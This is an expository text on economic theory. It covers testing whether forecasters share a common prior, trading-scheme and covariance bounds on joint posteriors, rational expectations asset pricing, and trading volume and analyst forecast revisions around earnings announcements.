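Ben says 1/2 exactly when Ana says 9/40 or 3/4, so under a common prior their average posteriors on those occasions should be equal. Ana's average is 0.5013 and Ben's is 0.5. The difference is small, but it rules out a common prior. Comparing intervals would not reveal it, because any interval that contains both 9/40 and 3/4 also contains Ana's middle posterior.

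### Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1

The condition is much simpler when each forecaster has only two possible posteriors. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and each forecaster says either r or 1 − r, with r above 1/2. Arieli and colleagues show that a joint distribution of these forecasts is feasible if and only if the forecasters agree with probability at least 2r − 1.

Counting errors gives the same bound. A forecaster errs when her forecast is on the wrong side of 1/2, so a calibrated forecaster who says r or 1 − r errs with probability 1 − r. When Ana and Ben disagree, exactly one of them errs, so they disagree with probability at most 2(1 − r). They reach this limit if they never err on the same drug. If both always forecast 0.9 or 0.1, each errs on one drug in ten, so they disagree on at most two in ten and agree on at least eight.

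| r | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98.02% |

For confident forecasters, the lower limit on agreement is just below what independent errors would produce. Even slightly more disagreement would therefore contradict the common prior, but detecting it takes a lot of data. If the true disagreement rate is 20%, the rate observed over 100 drugs has a standard error of four percentage points, so observing 25% would be weak evidence of extra disagreement.

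### Independent and opposed forecasts

If Ana's and Ben's signals about a drug are independent given whether it works, their forecasts tend to move together, because a drug that works tends to give both of them good news. With other information structures, Ana's forecast can be completely uninformative about Ben's.

Arieli and colleagues describe a structure due to Gutmann and colleagues (1991). Ana's and Ben's forecasts are the two coordinates of a point in a unit square, which is split into two triangles by the diagonal where the forecasts add up to 1. If the drug works, the point is drawn uniformly at random from the triangle above the diagonal, and if it fails, from the triangle below. Each forecaster sees only their own coordinate. The prior is 1/2 and the triangles have equal areas, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square. Suppose Ana's coordinate is 0.7. The line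 at 0.7 runs for a length of 0.7 through the upper triangle and 0.3 through the lower one, so her posterior is 0.7. Because the point is uniform over the square, Ana learns nothing about Ben's forecast from her own. But anyone who sees both forecasts knows whether the drug works, because it works exactly when they add up to more than 1.

Independence limits how informative two forecasts can be. Arieli and colleagues consider two forecasters with the same distribution of posteriors, symmetric around a prior of 1/2. Their posteriors can be independent if and only if the uniform distribution on [0, 1] is a mean-preserving spread of theirs, meaning that spreading out each posterior without changing its average can produce the uniform distribution. Forecasters who say r or 1 − r can therefore be independent only if r is at most 3/4. This matches the table above, where the lowest possible agreement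 reaches 50% at r = 3/4.

Forecasts can even be negatively correlated. Suppose Ana has a test that is right three times in four, so she forecasts 3/4 or 1/4. Ben learns the truth exactly when Ana's test is wrong, and otherwise learns nothing. He is equally likely to learn nothing whether or not the drug works, so in that case he stays at 1/2. When Ana says 3/4, Ben says 1/2 or 0, and when she says 1/4, he says 1/2 or 1. The covariance of their forecasts is −1/32 and their correlation is −1/2.

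Arieli and colleagues prove that, with a prior of 1/2, no information structure gives a covariance below −1/32. Their proof is geometric, but there is also a short algebraic one. Let d be 1/2 if the drug works and −1/2 if it fails. Let u and v be Ana's and Ben's posteriors minus 1/2. Since u is the expected value of d given Ana's information, the average of u × d equals the average of u², and the same holds for v. Now square u + v − d/2 and take the average. The terms in u² and v² cancel against those in u × d and v × d, which leaves

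2 × (average of u × v) + 1/16.

The average of a square cannot be negative, so the average of u × v, which is the covariance, is at least −1/32.

This bound is easy to apply because the observer only needs the covariance of the two series of forecasts, but it is weaker than the full condition. The opposed forecasters, one of whom says 0 whenever the other says 1, have a covariance of −1/4 and fail the test badly. Forecasters who say 0.9 or 0.1 and agree 60% of the time have a covariance of +0.032 and pass, although the full condition requires them to agree at least 80% of the time.

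### Three or more forecasters

Arieli and colleagues give a test for any number of forecasters, since comparing them two at a time is not enough when there are more than two. The test is based on a dealer who trades tickets that pay 1 if the drug works. A *trading scheme* sets, for each forecaster i and each posterior x, a number of tickets a_i(x) between −1 and 1. The dealer sells her that many tickets at a price of x each, or buys from her if the number is negative.

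Each forecaster pays or receives exactly what she thinks the tickets are worth. The offer depends only on her own posterior, so she learns nothing from it. If the forecasters share a prior, they all break even on average, and so does the dealer. But we can also work out the least the dealer could earn. The dealer takes in the sum of a_i(x_i) × x_i. If the dealer has sold more tickets than it has bought, it owes at most 1 for each extra ticket. If it has bought more than it has sold, the extra tickets are worth at least zero. The dealer's profit is therefore at least

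sum of a_i(x_i) × x_i − max(0, sum of a_i(x_i)).

If the dealer's average profit is positive under some scheme, the distribution is not feasible, because the dealer cannot make money from people who all break even. Arieli and colleagues also prove the converse: if no scheme gives a positive average, the distribution is feasible. With two forecasters, the quantitative agreement theorem follows from the scheme in which the dealer sells Ana a ticket when her forecast is in A and buys one from Ben when his is in B.

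Suppose three forecasters have independent posteriors, each uniform between 0 and 1. The two-triangle construction shows that every pair is feasible. Suppose also that the dealer sells a ticket to anyone whose posterior is above 2/3 and buys one from anyone whose posterior is below 1/3. On average the dealer collects 5/18 from each forecaster in sales and pays 1/18 for purchases, a net of 2/9 per forecaster and 6/9 in total.

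We can find what the dealer might owe by dividing each forecaster's range into thirds, which gives 27 equally likely combinations. The dealer is three tickets short in one of them, two short in three and one short in six, so the average shortfall is (3 + 6 + 6)/27, or 5/9. The dealer therefore earns at least 1/9 on average, and no common prior can produce the three sets of forecasts. With only two forecasters, the same scheme brings in 4/9 and the average shortfall is also 4/9, so the dealer is not sure of a profit.

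Variances lead to the same conclusion. By the algebra that gave the covariance bound, the variances of uncorrelated posteriors cannot add up to more than p(1 − p), the variance of the state. A uniform posterior has a variance of 1/12, so three of them would use up all of the 1/4 available when p = 1/2. That would require their deviations from 1/2 to always add up to exactly 1/2 or −1/2, which is impossible if the three are independent. Because the variance of a yes-or-no state is limited, only a limited number of people can have independent forecasts this informative.

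Some infeasible distributions satisfy the variance limit. Arieli and colleagues consider three independent forecasters who say 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14 with equal probability. Their variances add up to 0.16, which is within the limit, and every pair is feasible, but the three together are not. To prove this with a trading scheme, the dealer has to trade fractions of a ticket, or buy from a forecaster at some posteriors and sell to her at others.

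Morris extends the test to any finite number of states, for distributions with finitely many posteriors. An outsider offers each forecaster a bet on the state, with terms that depend on her posterior and that she considers exactly fair. If the outsider would profit on average even if the state were the worst one for the outsider on every occasion, the forecasters' beliefs cannot come from a common prior. If no set of fair bets would produce such a profit, they can. The proof combines his no-trade theorem with a minimax argument, and with two states the test reduces to the trading schemes above.

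### What one occasion can reveal

These tests all use frequencies. Questioning Ana and Ben in depth on a single occasion is a poor substitute, because Lipman showed that a common prior can match their answers up to any finite level. The exception is when their priors give positive probability to different sets of states, as when Ana is certain that the drug fails and also certain that Ben gives failure a probability of zero.

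Lipman's construction shows why frequencies are more revealing. Suppose Ana gives the drug a 2/3 probability of working, Ben gives it 1/3, neither receives any information, and all this is common knowledge. To match their beliefs up to level N, Lipman makes 2^N copies of the state "works" and 2^N copies of "fails", all equally likely under a common prior. Ana cannot tell the first two copies of "works" from the first copy of "fails", the next two from the second copy, and so on. In each of these cells, she believes the drug works with probability 2/3. Ben's cells each contain one copy of "works" and two of "fails", so he believes 1/3. In the first copy of either state, Ana and Ben have the same beliefs up to level N as in the original model.

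But Ana uses up her copies of "works" twice as fast as her copies of "fails". Half of the copies of "fails" are left over, and they form a last cell in which she is certain that the drug fails. In the same way, Ben has a last cell in which he is certain that it works. Counting the copies gives the joint distribution of their posteriors, which is the same for every N:

| Ana's posterior | Ben's posterior | Probability |
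|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the original model, Ana says 2/3 and Ben says 1/3 every time. In the imitation they do so only half the time, and no common prior can produce this pair of forecasts more often. Let q be the probability of the pair. The drug fails in a third of the cases where Ana says 2/3, and it works in a third of the cases where Ben says 1/3. Every occurrence of the pair falls into one of these two groups, so q is at most a third of the sum of the probabilities that Ana says 2/3 and that Ben says 1/3. That sum is at most 1 + q, so q ≤ (1 + q)/3 and hence q ≤ 1/2. An observer who sees this pair for 90 drugs out of 100 has strong evidence against a common prior that is correct on average, without asking either forecaster about the other.

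Lipman (2010), in *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models*, finds that when there are countably infinitely many states, the priors must also have tail probabilities that go to zero at the same rate.

### What data a test needs

The observer needs many occasions to test for a common prior, even when there are many forecasters. Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, cite Molavi's result that a common prior can explain any single cross-section of posteriors, however polarised.

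An observer who sees many occasions can test for a common prior without knowing who said what. Arieli and Babichenko suppose that the prior is 1/2 and that nine people each say 1/4 or 3/4. Under a common prior, an average of three quarters of the group say 3/4 when the drug works, and one quarter do when it fails. The number of people saying 3/4 must therefore vary enough between drugs that their share averages at least 75% in the more optimistic half of cases. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the more optimistic half has between five and nine people saying 3/4, an average share of 78%, so a common prior can produce this pattern. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8, that average is only 72%, so no common prior fits. A group that is always evenly split fails the test by an even wider margin.

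The prior can differ across occasions. If Ana and Ben share a prior for each drug, but it is 0.1 for some drugs and 0.6 for others, the pooled record is still feasible, because we can treat the type of drug as a public signal. Pooling can hide violations that cancel out, but it does not create false ones. Selective publication can create them, since analysts who publish only when they disagree will fail any test of agreement, whatever their priors.

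If the observer also learns which drugs worked, she can test whether each forecaster is calibrated and no longer needs to compare the forecasters with each other. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, consider the distribution of posteriors separately for each state. They find that a common prior restricts each person's forecasts but not how different people's forecasts are related within a state. If each forecaster is given a number to use as her forecast, the numbers can be correlated in any way within each state, because whether a number is the right posterior depends only on how often she receives it in each state. The joint tests are useful when outcomes are unknown or will take years to arrive. They check whether any possible set of outcomes could make all the forecasters calibrated at once.

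Forecasters can therefore fail the joint test even though they share a prior. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that their sources are right nine times in ten and make independent errors, when in fact the sources are right only six times in ten. Their shared distribution over states and signals is wrong. They forecast 0.9 or 0.1 and agree on only 52% of drugs, below the 80% that the test requires. Each one's forecasts still average 1/2, so checking the martingale condition would not reveal the problem.

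They can also pass without sharing a prior over signals as well as states. Suppose Ana and Ben see the same coin toss, which has nothing to do with whether the drug works. Ana thinks the coin predicts success, so she says 0.9 after one side and 0.1 after the other, while Ben ignores it and always says 0.5. The observer sees the same forecasts she would see if Ana had a good private source and Ben had none. Outcome data would reveal Ana's mistake, because only half of the drugs she gives a 90% chance would work.

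Observers rarely see people's complete posteriors. In *Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade*, Corrao and Morris (2021) show how to test for a common prior when the observer sees only some feature of each person's beliefs, such as an expected value or a chosen action. Many different beliefs may be consistent with that feature, so Corrao and Morris let the outsider offer only bets that a person would accept under every one of those beliefs. The observations are consistent with a common prior if and only if no collection of such bets gives the outsider a sure average profit.

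If the unknown is a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients who will respond to a drug, and forecasters report only its expected value, this test is the same as the one with trading schemes. This is because replacing the quantity with a lottery that pays 1 with probability equal to the quantity, and 0 otherwise, leaves every forecaster's expected value unchanged. If the observer sees only actions in a game, what she can test depends on the payoffs. The joint distributions of states and actions that pass are the game's Bayes correlated equilibria, meaning those that some information structure could produce among optimising players with a common prior.

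## A market price that reveals what traders know

Tests of two forecasters require forecasts that an observer seldom has, but anyone can see a market price, which depends on the beliefs of everyone who trades. If Ben's sources make him optimistic about a company, his buying pushes up its share price, and Ana can learn something about his sources from the price. In a *rational expectations equilibrium*, traders share a correct model of the market and draw such inferences correctly. This combines a common prior with the further assumption that the prior is correct on average. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, credit Grossman (1976), Hellwig (1980), and Diamond and Verrecchia (1981) with showing how to construct such equilibria.

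### Signals and demand

Suppose a share will pay an unknown amount v. All traders have read the same public report, and based on it they believe that v is normally distributed around an estimate y. This public belief has *precision* h, where precision is one divided by the variance. Trader i also has a private signal x_i, equal to v plus a normally distributed error with precision k. The errors are independent, and there are so many traders that the average signal equals v. The traders' combined signals would therefore reveal the payoff, though no single trader knows it.

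Bayes' rule weights normally distributed evidence by its precision. Given the public estimate y and her own signal x_i, trader i expects a payoff of (h × y + k × x_i)/(h + k), and her belief has precision h + k.

The traders have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their appetite for a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Utility from wealth W is −exp(−rW), where r measures risk aversion. If wealth is normally distributed, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising average wealth minus r/2 times its variance. A trader who expects a payoff of m with precision T, and who buys D shares at price P, has an average gain of D × (m − P) with a variance of D²/T. She therefore maximises

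D × (m − P) − r × D²/(2T),

and her best choice is

D = (m − P) × T / r.

Her demand is the expected payoff minus the price, times precision, divided by risk aversion. If m is below P, she sells short.

The last part of the model is a random supply of s shares per trader, with an average of zero. It represents the trades of noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the payoff.

### How the price becomes a signal

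Suppose first that traders ignore what the price might tell them. Their average demand must equal s, so

h × y + k × v − (h + k) × P = r × s.

Anyone who knows y and P can rearrange this to find q = v − (r/k) × s. This is the payoff plus some noise from the random supply, so the price gives every trader a further signal, which they all share. Its precision is

c = (k/r)² / (variance of s).

The price is more informative when traders have better private signals or tolerate more risk, because both lead them to trade more aggressively on what they know. Halving risk aversion quadruples c.

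Traders who notice this will use q, which changes their demand and hence the price. Trader i now expects a payoff of (h × y + k × x_i + c × q)/(h + k + c). Setting average demand equal to supply gives

P = [h × y + (k + c) × q] / (h + k + c).

Traders can still work out q from P and y, so the inference they started with remains correct, and this is the equilibrium.

For example, suppose the public estimate is 100, the public belief and the private signals each have a standard deviation of 10, r is 0.1, and supply has a standard deviation of one share per trader. The noise in q then also has a standard deviation of 10, so each trader gives equal weight to y, x_i and q. If the payoff is 112 and supply is zero, q is 112 and the price is 108. If the payoff is still 112 but noise traders sell one share per trader, q is 102 and the price is 101.3. Nobody can tell whether the lower price reflects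 bad news or extra supply. If traders had ignored the price, it would have been 106 with zero supply and 101 with the extra supply. When traders learn from the price, it is closer to the payoff if there is no supply shock, but it is more sensitive to such shocks.

### News moves the price but not the holdings

Substituting the equilibrium price into the demand formula gives a simple result for each trader's holding:

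D_i = s + (k/r) × (x_i − v).

The public estimate has dropped out. Everyone holds an equal share of the supply, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the error in their private signal. Suppose Ana's signal is 121 and Ben's is 106, with a payoff of 112 and no supply, and compare two possible reports:

| Public estimate | Price | Ana expects | Ana holds | Ben expects | Ben holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
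| 100 | 108 | 111 | 0.9 | 106 | −0.6 |
| 106 | 110 | 113 | 0.9 | 108 | −0.6 |

The better report raises the price and both traders' estimates by 2, so neither trader has a reason to change position. According to *The more we know on the fundamental, the less we agree* (Kondor, 2011), standard models therefore predict no abnormal volume when public news moves the price, a prediction that can be tested with data on earnings announcements.

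The result holds only if traders' private signals are equally precise. If some traders have more precise signals, they sell to the less informed after good public news, because their estimates respond less to the news than the price does.

This result doesn't require a common prior. Suppose Ana was more optimistic than Ben before the report came out. Her optimism adds an amount to her holding that the report doesn't change, as long as the two agree on how precise the report is. This is the counterpart for normal distributions of the constant gap in log-odds between investors who interpret a signal the same way. If a public report makes people with equally precise signals trade with each other, that is evidence against a shared likelihood, not a shared prior.

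### What others will pay

So far each trader has held her shares until they pay out. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Allen and colleagues model such investment with traders who buy on one date and sell to newcomers on the next. Apart from a term for the risk of absorbing supply, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which is itself an average expectation of the payoff.

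One person's expectation of her own future expectation equals her present expectation, by the martingale condition. Averages across people don't have this property. Leave aside learning from prices for a moment, and let w = k/(h + k) be the weight that traders give to their private signals. The average expectation of the payoff is

(1 − w) × y + w × v.

To predict this average, trader i replaces v with her own expectation, (1 − w) × y + w × x_i. Averaging these predictions over all traders gives

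(1 − w²) × y + w² × v.

The weight on the public estimate has risen from 1 − w to 1 − w². Everyone has seen the public estimate, so it is a better guide to other people's opinions than to the payoff. In the example, w is 1/2, so the average expectation is 106, the average expectation of the average expectation is 103, and a third round gives 101.5. After k rounds the weight on v is wᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, leaving only the public estimate. Allen and colleagues cite Samet's finding that, for any information structure with a common prior, repeated average expectations converge to the expectation based on public information alone.

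Learning from prices weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are two trading dates, each with a fresh draw of supply and new traders whose private signals are as precise as before. If the payoff is 112, the first price averages 105.0 over the supply shocks, while the average expectation of the payoff is 106.7. On the second date both average 108.3. Allen and colleagues prove that the price always lags the average expectation in this way until the last trading date.

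An investor who did not know the payoff could not profit from the slow rise from 100 to 105 to 108, even though it looks like momentum, the tendency of recent price changes to continue. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2023), in *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability*, cite Banerjee, Kaniel and Kremer's objection that returns in such a model should reverse when traders learn from prices. Someone who sees only public information can expect a price change only as a reward for absorbing supply. A high price suggests that supply was low, so the price is more likely to fall than to rise.

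Kyle and colleagues obtain momentum by dropping the common prior over signals and assuming that each trader thinks her own signals are more precise than other people's. Even if everyone values a share at $30, each trader expects the others to discover their mistakes and lower their valuations, so each wants to sell now and buy back later. This keeps the price below $30 and makes it adjust slowly. Calibrated to data, the model produces momentum over one to two years and reversals over longer periods. Observed momentum therefore counts against the simplest common-prior model, though it doesn't show that overconfidence is the cause.

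The extra weight on public information also depends on how long traders hold shares. Allen and colleagues find that this extra weight disappears in a two-date model with very noisy supply if the same traders stay until the payoff. Kurz (2006), in *Beauty Contests Under Private Information and Diverse Beliefs*, adds that with enough rounds of trading, the accumulated prices reveal the payoff and the public estimate no longer matters.

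When traders have short horizons, public news can increase their disagreement about prices. In Kondor's example, the payoff is the sum of two independent parts. One group of traders has private signals about the first part and will have to sell to a second group, which has signals about the second part. Without an announcement, members of the first group agree about what the second group thinks, since their own signals are irrelevant to it. After a noisy public announcement of the total, a member of the first group whose signal is high compared with the announcement infers that the second part is probably low, and so expects a low resale price. A member with a low signal expects a high price. They now disagree less about the payoff but more about the price, even though they have a common prior and agree on how to interpret the announcement.

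### Do investors learn from prices?

Prices from a single round of trading cannot show whether traders learn from them. If the traders in the numerical example ignored the price, but had private signals twice as precise and were twice as risk-averse, the price would be the same as before for every payoff and every level of supply. *Learning from Prices and the Dispersion in Beliefs* (Banerjee, 2011) makes this point about Hellwig's model and an older one by Lintner in which investors use only their private information.

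To test whether investors learn from prices, Banerjee models investors who buy shares, collect a dividend and sell to the next generation. At one extreme, they know that other people's signals are as good as their own, so they learn from the price as in a rational expectations equilibrium. At the other, each investor ignores the price because they believe everyone else's signals are worthless. The test compares shares on which investors disagree a lot with shares on which they disagree little.

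Disagreement is greatest when signals are of middling quality, since investors disregard very poor signals and very good ones tell everybody the same thing. If investors ignore prices, they disagree most when they are most sure of themselves, so they see little risk and accept a low return. If they learn from prices, more disagreement makes them rely more on the price. The price then reacts more strongly to dividend news and supply shocks, which makes the share riskier to resell. The two cases therefore give opposite predictions for everything except volume:

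| As disagreement increases | If investors learn from prices | If they ignore prices | US shares, 1983–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | rises | falls | mixed |
| Volatility | rises | falls | rises on all four measures |
| Market beta (sensitivity to the whole market) | rises | falls | rises on all four measures |
| Link between volume and the size of price changes | rises | falls | rises on all four measures |
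| Correlation between successive returns | falls | rises | falls on one measure, unclear on three |
| Volume | rises | rises | does not separate the two |

Each month, Banerjee sorted firms into fifths by disagreement, measured by trading volume and by three versions of the spread in analysts' earnings forecasts. The data cover more than 2,000 firms in an average month. The fifth with the most disagreement had an average beta between 0.15 and 0.56 higher than the fifth with the least. Average monthly returns fell from 2.3% in the lowest fifth to 1.1% in the highest when disagreement was measured by the unscaled forecast spread, but rose from 0.9% to 2.7% when it was measured by volume. The other two measures showed no clear difference in returns.

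Banerjee concludes that investors learn from prices on average, though less in some shares than in others. In the model, volume and volatility can be negatively correlated across shares only if investors ignore prices. The 10% of firms with the lowest correlation between volume and volatility were smaller than the 10% with the highest, and had about two fewer analysts per firm.

The evidence is weaker than the number of matching signs suggests. Banerjee acknowledges that the spread of forecasts may partly measure uncertainty about earnings, which could raise volatility whether or not anyone learns from prices. Larger supply shocks would raise both volume and volatility. The model also has a second equilibrium with much higher volatility, and simulations of it reverse the predicted signs. Banerjee sets it aside because it implies almost perfect reversal of returns, which does not appear in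 the data.

The conflicting results on returns may not come from measurement alone. Banerjee and Green (2013), in *Signal or noise?*, model investors who don't know whether the people they trade with are informed. When disagreement is low, more disagreement makes investors less certain about this, so expected returns rise. When disagreement is already high, more of it makes investors more confident that they are trading with noise traders, so expected returns fall. The sign of the relation between disagreement and expected returns therefore doesn't show whether investors learn from prices.

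Even clear evidence that investors learn from prices would not establish a common prior. Investors who start with different estimates of the payoff can still learn from prices if they think other people's signals are informative.

### Can private information explain anything?

Kurz argues that models with private information make no testable predictions, because nobody observes the information, and so make it possible "to prove anything". The formula for holdings shows the problem. For any list of holdings on a single occasion, an economist can choose private signals that produce it, by setting

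x_i = v + (r/k) × (D_i − s).

Kurz also doubts that such information exists about the aggregates to which economists often apply these models, such as interest rates, exchange rates, national output and stock indices. A company may have insiders, but it is hard to say what private data anyone could have about national output. Professional forecasters say they use published data, and they publish their forecasts and argue openly about methods, whereas people with valuable secrets would keep quiet. Kurz prefers to assume that people interpret the same data with different models, because economists can test that theory against the forecasts recorded in surveys.

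Banerjee (2019), in *Heterogenous Beliefs and Disagreement in Financial Markets*, likewise describes persistent public disagreement as difficult to reconcile with rational expectations and notes that economic forecasters rely mostly on public information.

Private information cannot fit every pattern in data from many occasions. By the demand formula, a trader who holds D shares expects to gain r × D/T on each. If the common prior is correct on average, her actual gain must average the same amount, whatever her signals were. In the example r/T is 3.3, so on the occasions when Ana holds 0.9 shares she should gain an average of 3 per share. A trader who regularly takes large positions and gains nothing contradicts the model. The tests for joint forecasts do not depend on where the forecasters got their information, so the survey data that Kurz recommends can test a common prior too.

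Other replies, such as Banerjee's comparison of shares, derive predictions that don't depend on anyone's particular signal. In *A Theory of Asset Prices based on Heterogeneous Investor Information*, Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski (2011) derive testable predictions for prices and returns from a gap between how strongly the payoff affects the price and how strongly it affects expected cash flows. The gap arises because the market combines investors' scattered information imperfectly.

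Kondor points out that models with different priors also have empirical problems. They usually imply that traders learn nothing from each other's actions, but studies of trading after public announcements find that a good deal of private information enters prices at that time. This reply is strongest for individual shares and does less to answer Kurz's question about what private information a forecaster of national output could have.

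### Without noise traders

The random supply is as hard to observe as the private signals, but without it the price would reveal v exactly, so nobody would pay for a private signal. Yet if nobody had one, the price would reveal nothing and a single informed trader could profit. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, which models usually avoid by including noise traders.

In *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) argues that the paradox comes from constant absolute risk aversion. If three groups of traders with independent private signals trade a share that pays 1 or 0 with equal prior probability, their pooled evidence is the sum of their log-odds. With constant absolute risk aversion, each group's demand is proportional to the gap between its log-odds and those of the price. When there is no outside supply, these demands must sum to zero,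 so the log-odds of the price are the average of the groups' log-odds. Multiplying that average by three gives the pooled evidence. Breugem proves that no other smooth, risk-averse utility function makes demand proportional to the gap in log-odds.

With logarithmic utility, for example, the price is the average of the groups' probabilities. Suppose three groups have log-odds of 2, −2 and 2 in one case, and 2/3 each in another. The pooled evidence is the same in both cases and justifies a belief of 0.88. With constant absolute risk aversion and traders who use only their own signals, the price is 0.66 in both cases. With logarithmic utility, it is 0.63 in the first and 0.66 in the second, so the price no longer identifies the pooled evidence.

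Breugem then lets traders learn from the price and solves the model numerically for people with constant relative risk aversion, who stake the same share of their wealth however rich they are. The price leaves about 9% of the variation in the pooled evidence unexplained when the risk-aversion coefficient is 0.5, and about 2% when it is 4. When the log-odds are 2, −2 and 2 and the coefficient is 0.5, the groups end up with beliefs of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.88 at a price of 0.79, and they trade. Breugem acknowledges that a price revealing everything is also an equilibrium, but argues that the partly revealing one is the one that remains as noise shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the equilibrium changes continuously as noise disappears.

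This numerical solution conflicts with the no-trade theorem, which covers all risk-averse traders, not only those with constant absolute risk aversion. Everyone in the model starts with riskless wealth, so nobody needs to hedge, and the groups would not trade if their beliefs were all correct given their signals and the price. The beliefs in the solution therefore cannot all be exactly right. Adding noise traders would remove the conflict.

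## Trading volume and forecasts around earnings announcements

When a company announces its quarterly earnings, everyone who follows it receives the same numbers at once, and trading in its shares usually jumps. *The more we know, the less we agree*, an empirical test of Kondor's theory of investors with different horizons, describes five decades of research that found large increases in volume after public news in many markets. In the market model of the previous section, public news changes the price but nobody's holdings if traders' private signals are equally precise. *Trading Volume and Price Reactions to Public Announcements* (Kim and Verrecchia, 1991) works out how much trade to expect when some traders know more than others.

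### How much trade a shared reading allows

Suppose trader i expects a payoff of m_i with precision T_i, and her risk aversion is r_i. By the demand formula, her holding at price P1 times her risk aversion is T_i × (m_i − P1). The company then announces z, which equals the payoff plus an error with precision n, and all traders agree on this. By Bayes' rule, her precision rises to T_i + n and her new expectation is (T_i × m_i + n × z)/(T_i + n). If the new price is P2, her new holding times her risk aversion is T_i × m_i + n × z − (T_i + n) × P2. Subtracting the old value gives

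r_i × change in holding = n × (z − P2) − T_i × (P2 − P1).

Her original expectation m_i has dropped out. The number of shares has not changed, so the changes in holdings must add up to zero. This requires n × (z − P2) to equal T × (P2 − P1), where T is the traders' average precision, with more weight on those who are less averse to risk. Traders differ in precision only because of their private signals, so

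change in holding = (K − k_i) × (P2 − P1) / r_i,

where k_i is the precision of trader i's private signal and K is the average. Kim and Verrecchia's traders also look ahead to the announcement when they first trade, but this gives the same result.

Volume is half the sum of everyone's changes, since each share sold is also a share bought. Per trader, it is therefore

1/2 × average of (|k_i − K| / r_i) × |P2 − P1|.

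Suppose half the traders have private signals with a precision of 0.015, the other half have signals with a precision of 0.005, and all have a risk aversion of 0.1. Each better-informed trader sells 0.1 shares to a less-informed one if the announcement raises the price by 2, and 0.4 shares if it raises the price by 8.

The formula also implies that nobody trades if the price stays the same. The price stays the same only when the announcement equals the old price, because market clearing makes P2 a weighted average of the two. In the earlier example, Ana expects 111 at a price of 108, with a precision of 0.03, and holds 0.9 shares. An announcement of 108 with precision 0.01 lowers her expectation to 110.25, so she expects to gain less on each share. But it also raises her precision to 0.04, which makes each share less risky. The two effects cancel, so she still wants 0.9 shares.

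As in the simpler model, different priors for the payoff don't matter, because m_i drops out. If some traders are more confident than others in their starting estimates, T_i varies more and volume is higher but still proportional to the price change. The prediction of zero volume at an unchanged price therefore tests whether traders agree on what the announcement means.

### Heavy trading at a steady price

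Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, compared trading volume with share returns around public announcements. They found considerable abnormal volume around earnings announcements even when the price hardly moved, and argued that this is inconsistent with the usual assumption that everyone interprets public information identically. They showed that their model of *differential interpretation*, in which people attach different likelihoods to the same public signal, fits the observed relation between volume and returns.

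We can see how differential interpretation works by adding it to the formula above. Suppose trader i thinks that the company's accounts understate the payoff by b_i, so that she reads an announcement of z as z + b_i. Repeating the derivation gives

change in holding = [n × (b_i − B) + (K − k_i) × (P2 − P1)] / r_i,

where B is the average of the b_i. The new term doesn't depend on the price change. If Ana reads an announcement of 108 as 110 and Ben reads it as 106, Ana buys 0.2 shares from Ben while the price stays at 108. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) derives a similar effect for an analyst's report. In its model, investors who interpret the report differently trade more than those in the Grossman–Stiglitz model.

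This test would not detect disagreement about how reliable an announcement is. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that an announcement of 108 points to a payoff of 108, but Ana thinks the accounts are precise and Ben thinks they are sloppy. If the price doesn't move, the announcement must equal the price, so neither has a reason to trade, however much weight they give it. Their disagreement only changes how much they trade when the price moves. Volume at a steady price is therefore evidence that people disagree about which payoff the announcement points to.

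Heavy trading with a small price change is not rare. Bamber and Cheon (1995), in *Differential Price and Volume Reactions to Accounting Earnings Announcements*, found that larger price reactions go with larger volume reactions on average, but that the two differ in nearly a quarter of announcements. Some of these mismatches are easy to explain, since the formula predicts a large price change with little trading when traders are about equally well informed. Kim and Verrecchia discuss Jain's 1988 finding that news about the money supply and consumer prices moved share prices without abnormal volume. Jain thought that investors interpret such news more uniformly than earnings. But the same pattern would appear if investors had similar amounts of private information about the economy, which is plausible if, as Kurz argues, hardly anyone has any.

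Trading volume on a day with zero return also does not prove that people read the news differently, because the price may have moved within the day. If it rises by 2 in the morning and falls by 2 in the afternoon, the formula has Ana selling shares to Ben and then buying them back, even though everyone read the news in the same way. Kim and Verrecchia's model has a second equilibrium, in which the prices before and after the announcement together reveal the payoff. Everyone then agrees, and any volume is possible. Kim and Verrecchia set this equilibrium aside as unrealistic.

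### Which forecast revisions a shared reading rules out

Kandel and Pearson's second test uses earnings forecasts published by stockbrokers' analysts, so it doesn't depend on why people trade. In the standard model of belief revision that it tests, each analyst's new forecast is a precision-weighted average of her old forecast and the news. If all analysts interpret the news as the same value z, every forecast moves towards z and none goes past it.

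Suppose Ana forecasts earnings of 12 and Ben forecasts 10. If Ana raises her forecast, z must be above 12, which is also above Ben's forecast, so Ben should raise his as well. If Ana raises and Ben cuts, they cannot have read the news alike. The same argument covers the other cases:

| Ana's new forecast (was 12) | Ben's new forecast (was 10) | Can a shared reading explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | No: the news would have to be above 12 and below 10 |
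| 10.5 | 11.5 | No: the news would have to be at most 10.5 and at least 11.5 |
| 11.5 | 10.5 | Yes, for example if the news is 11 |
| 13 | 13.5 | Yes, if the news is 14 and Ben was less sure of his old forecast |
| 14 | 10.5 | Yes, if the news is 15 and Ben was much surer of his old forecast |

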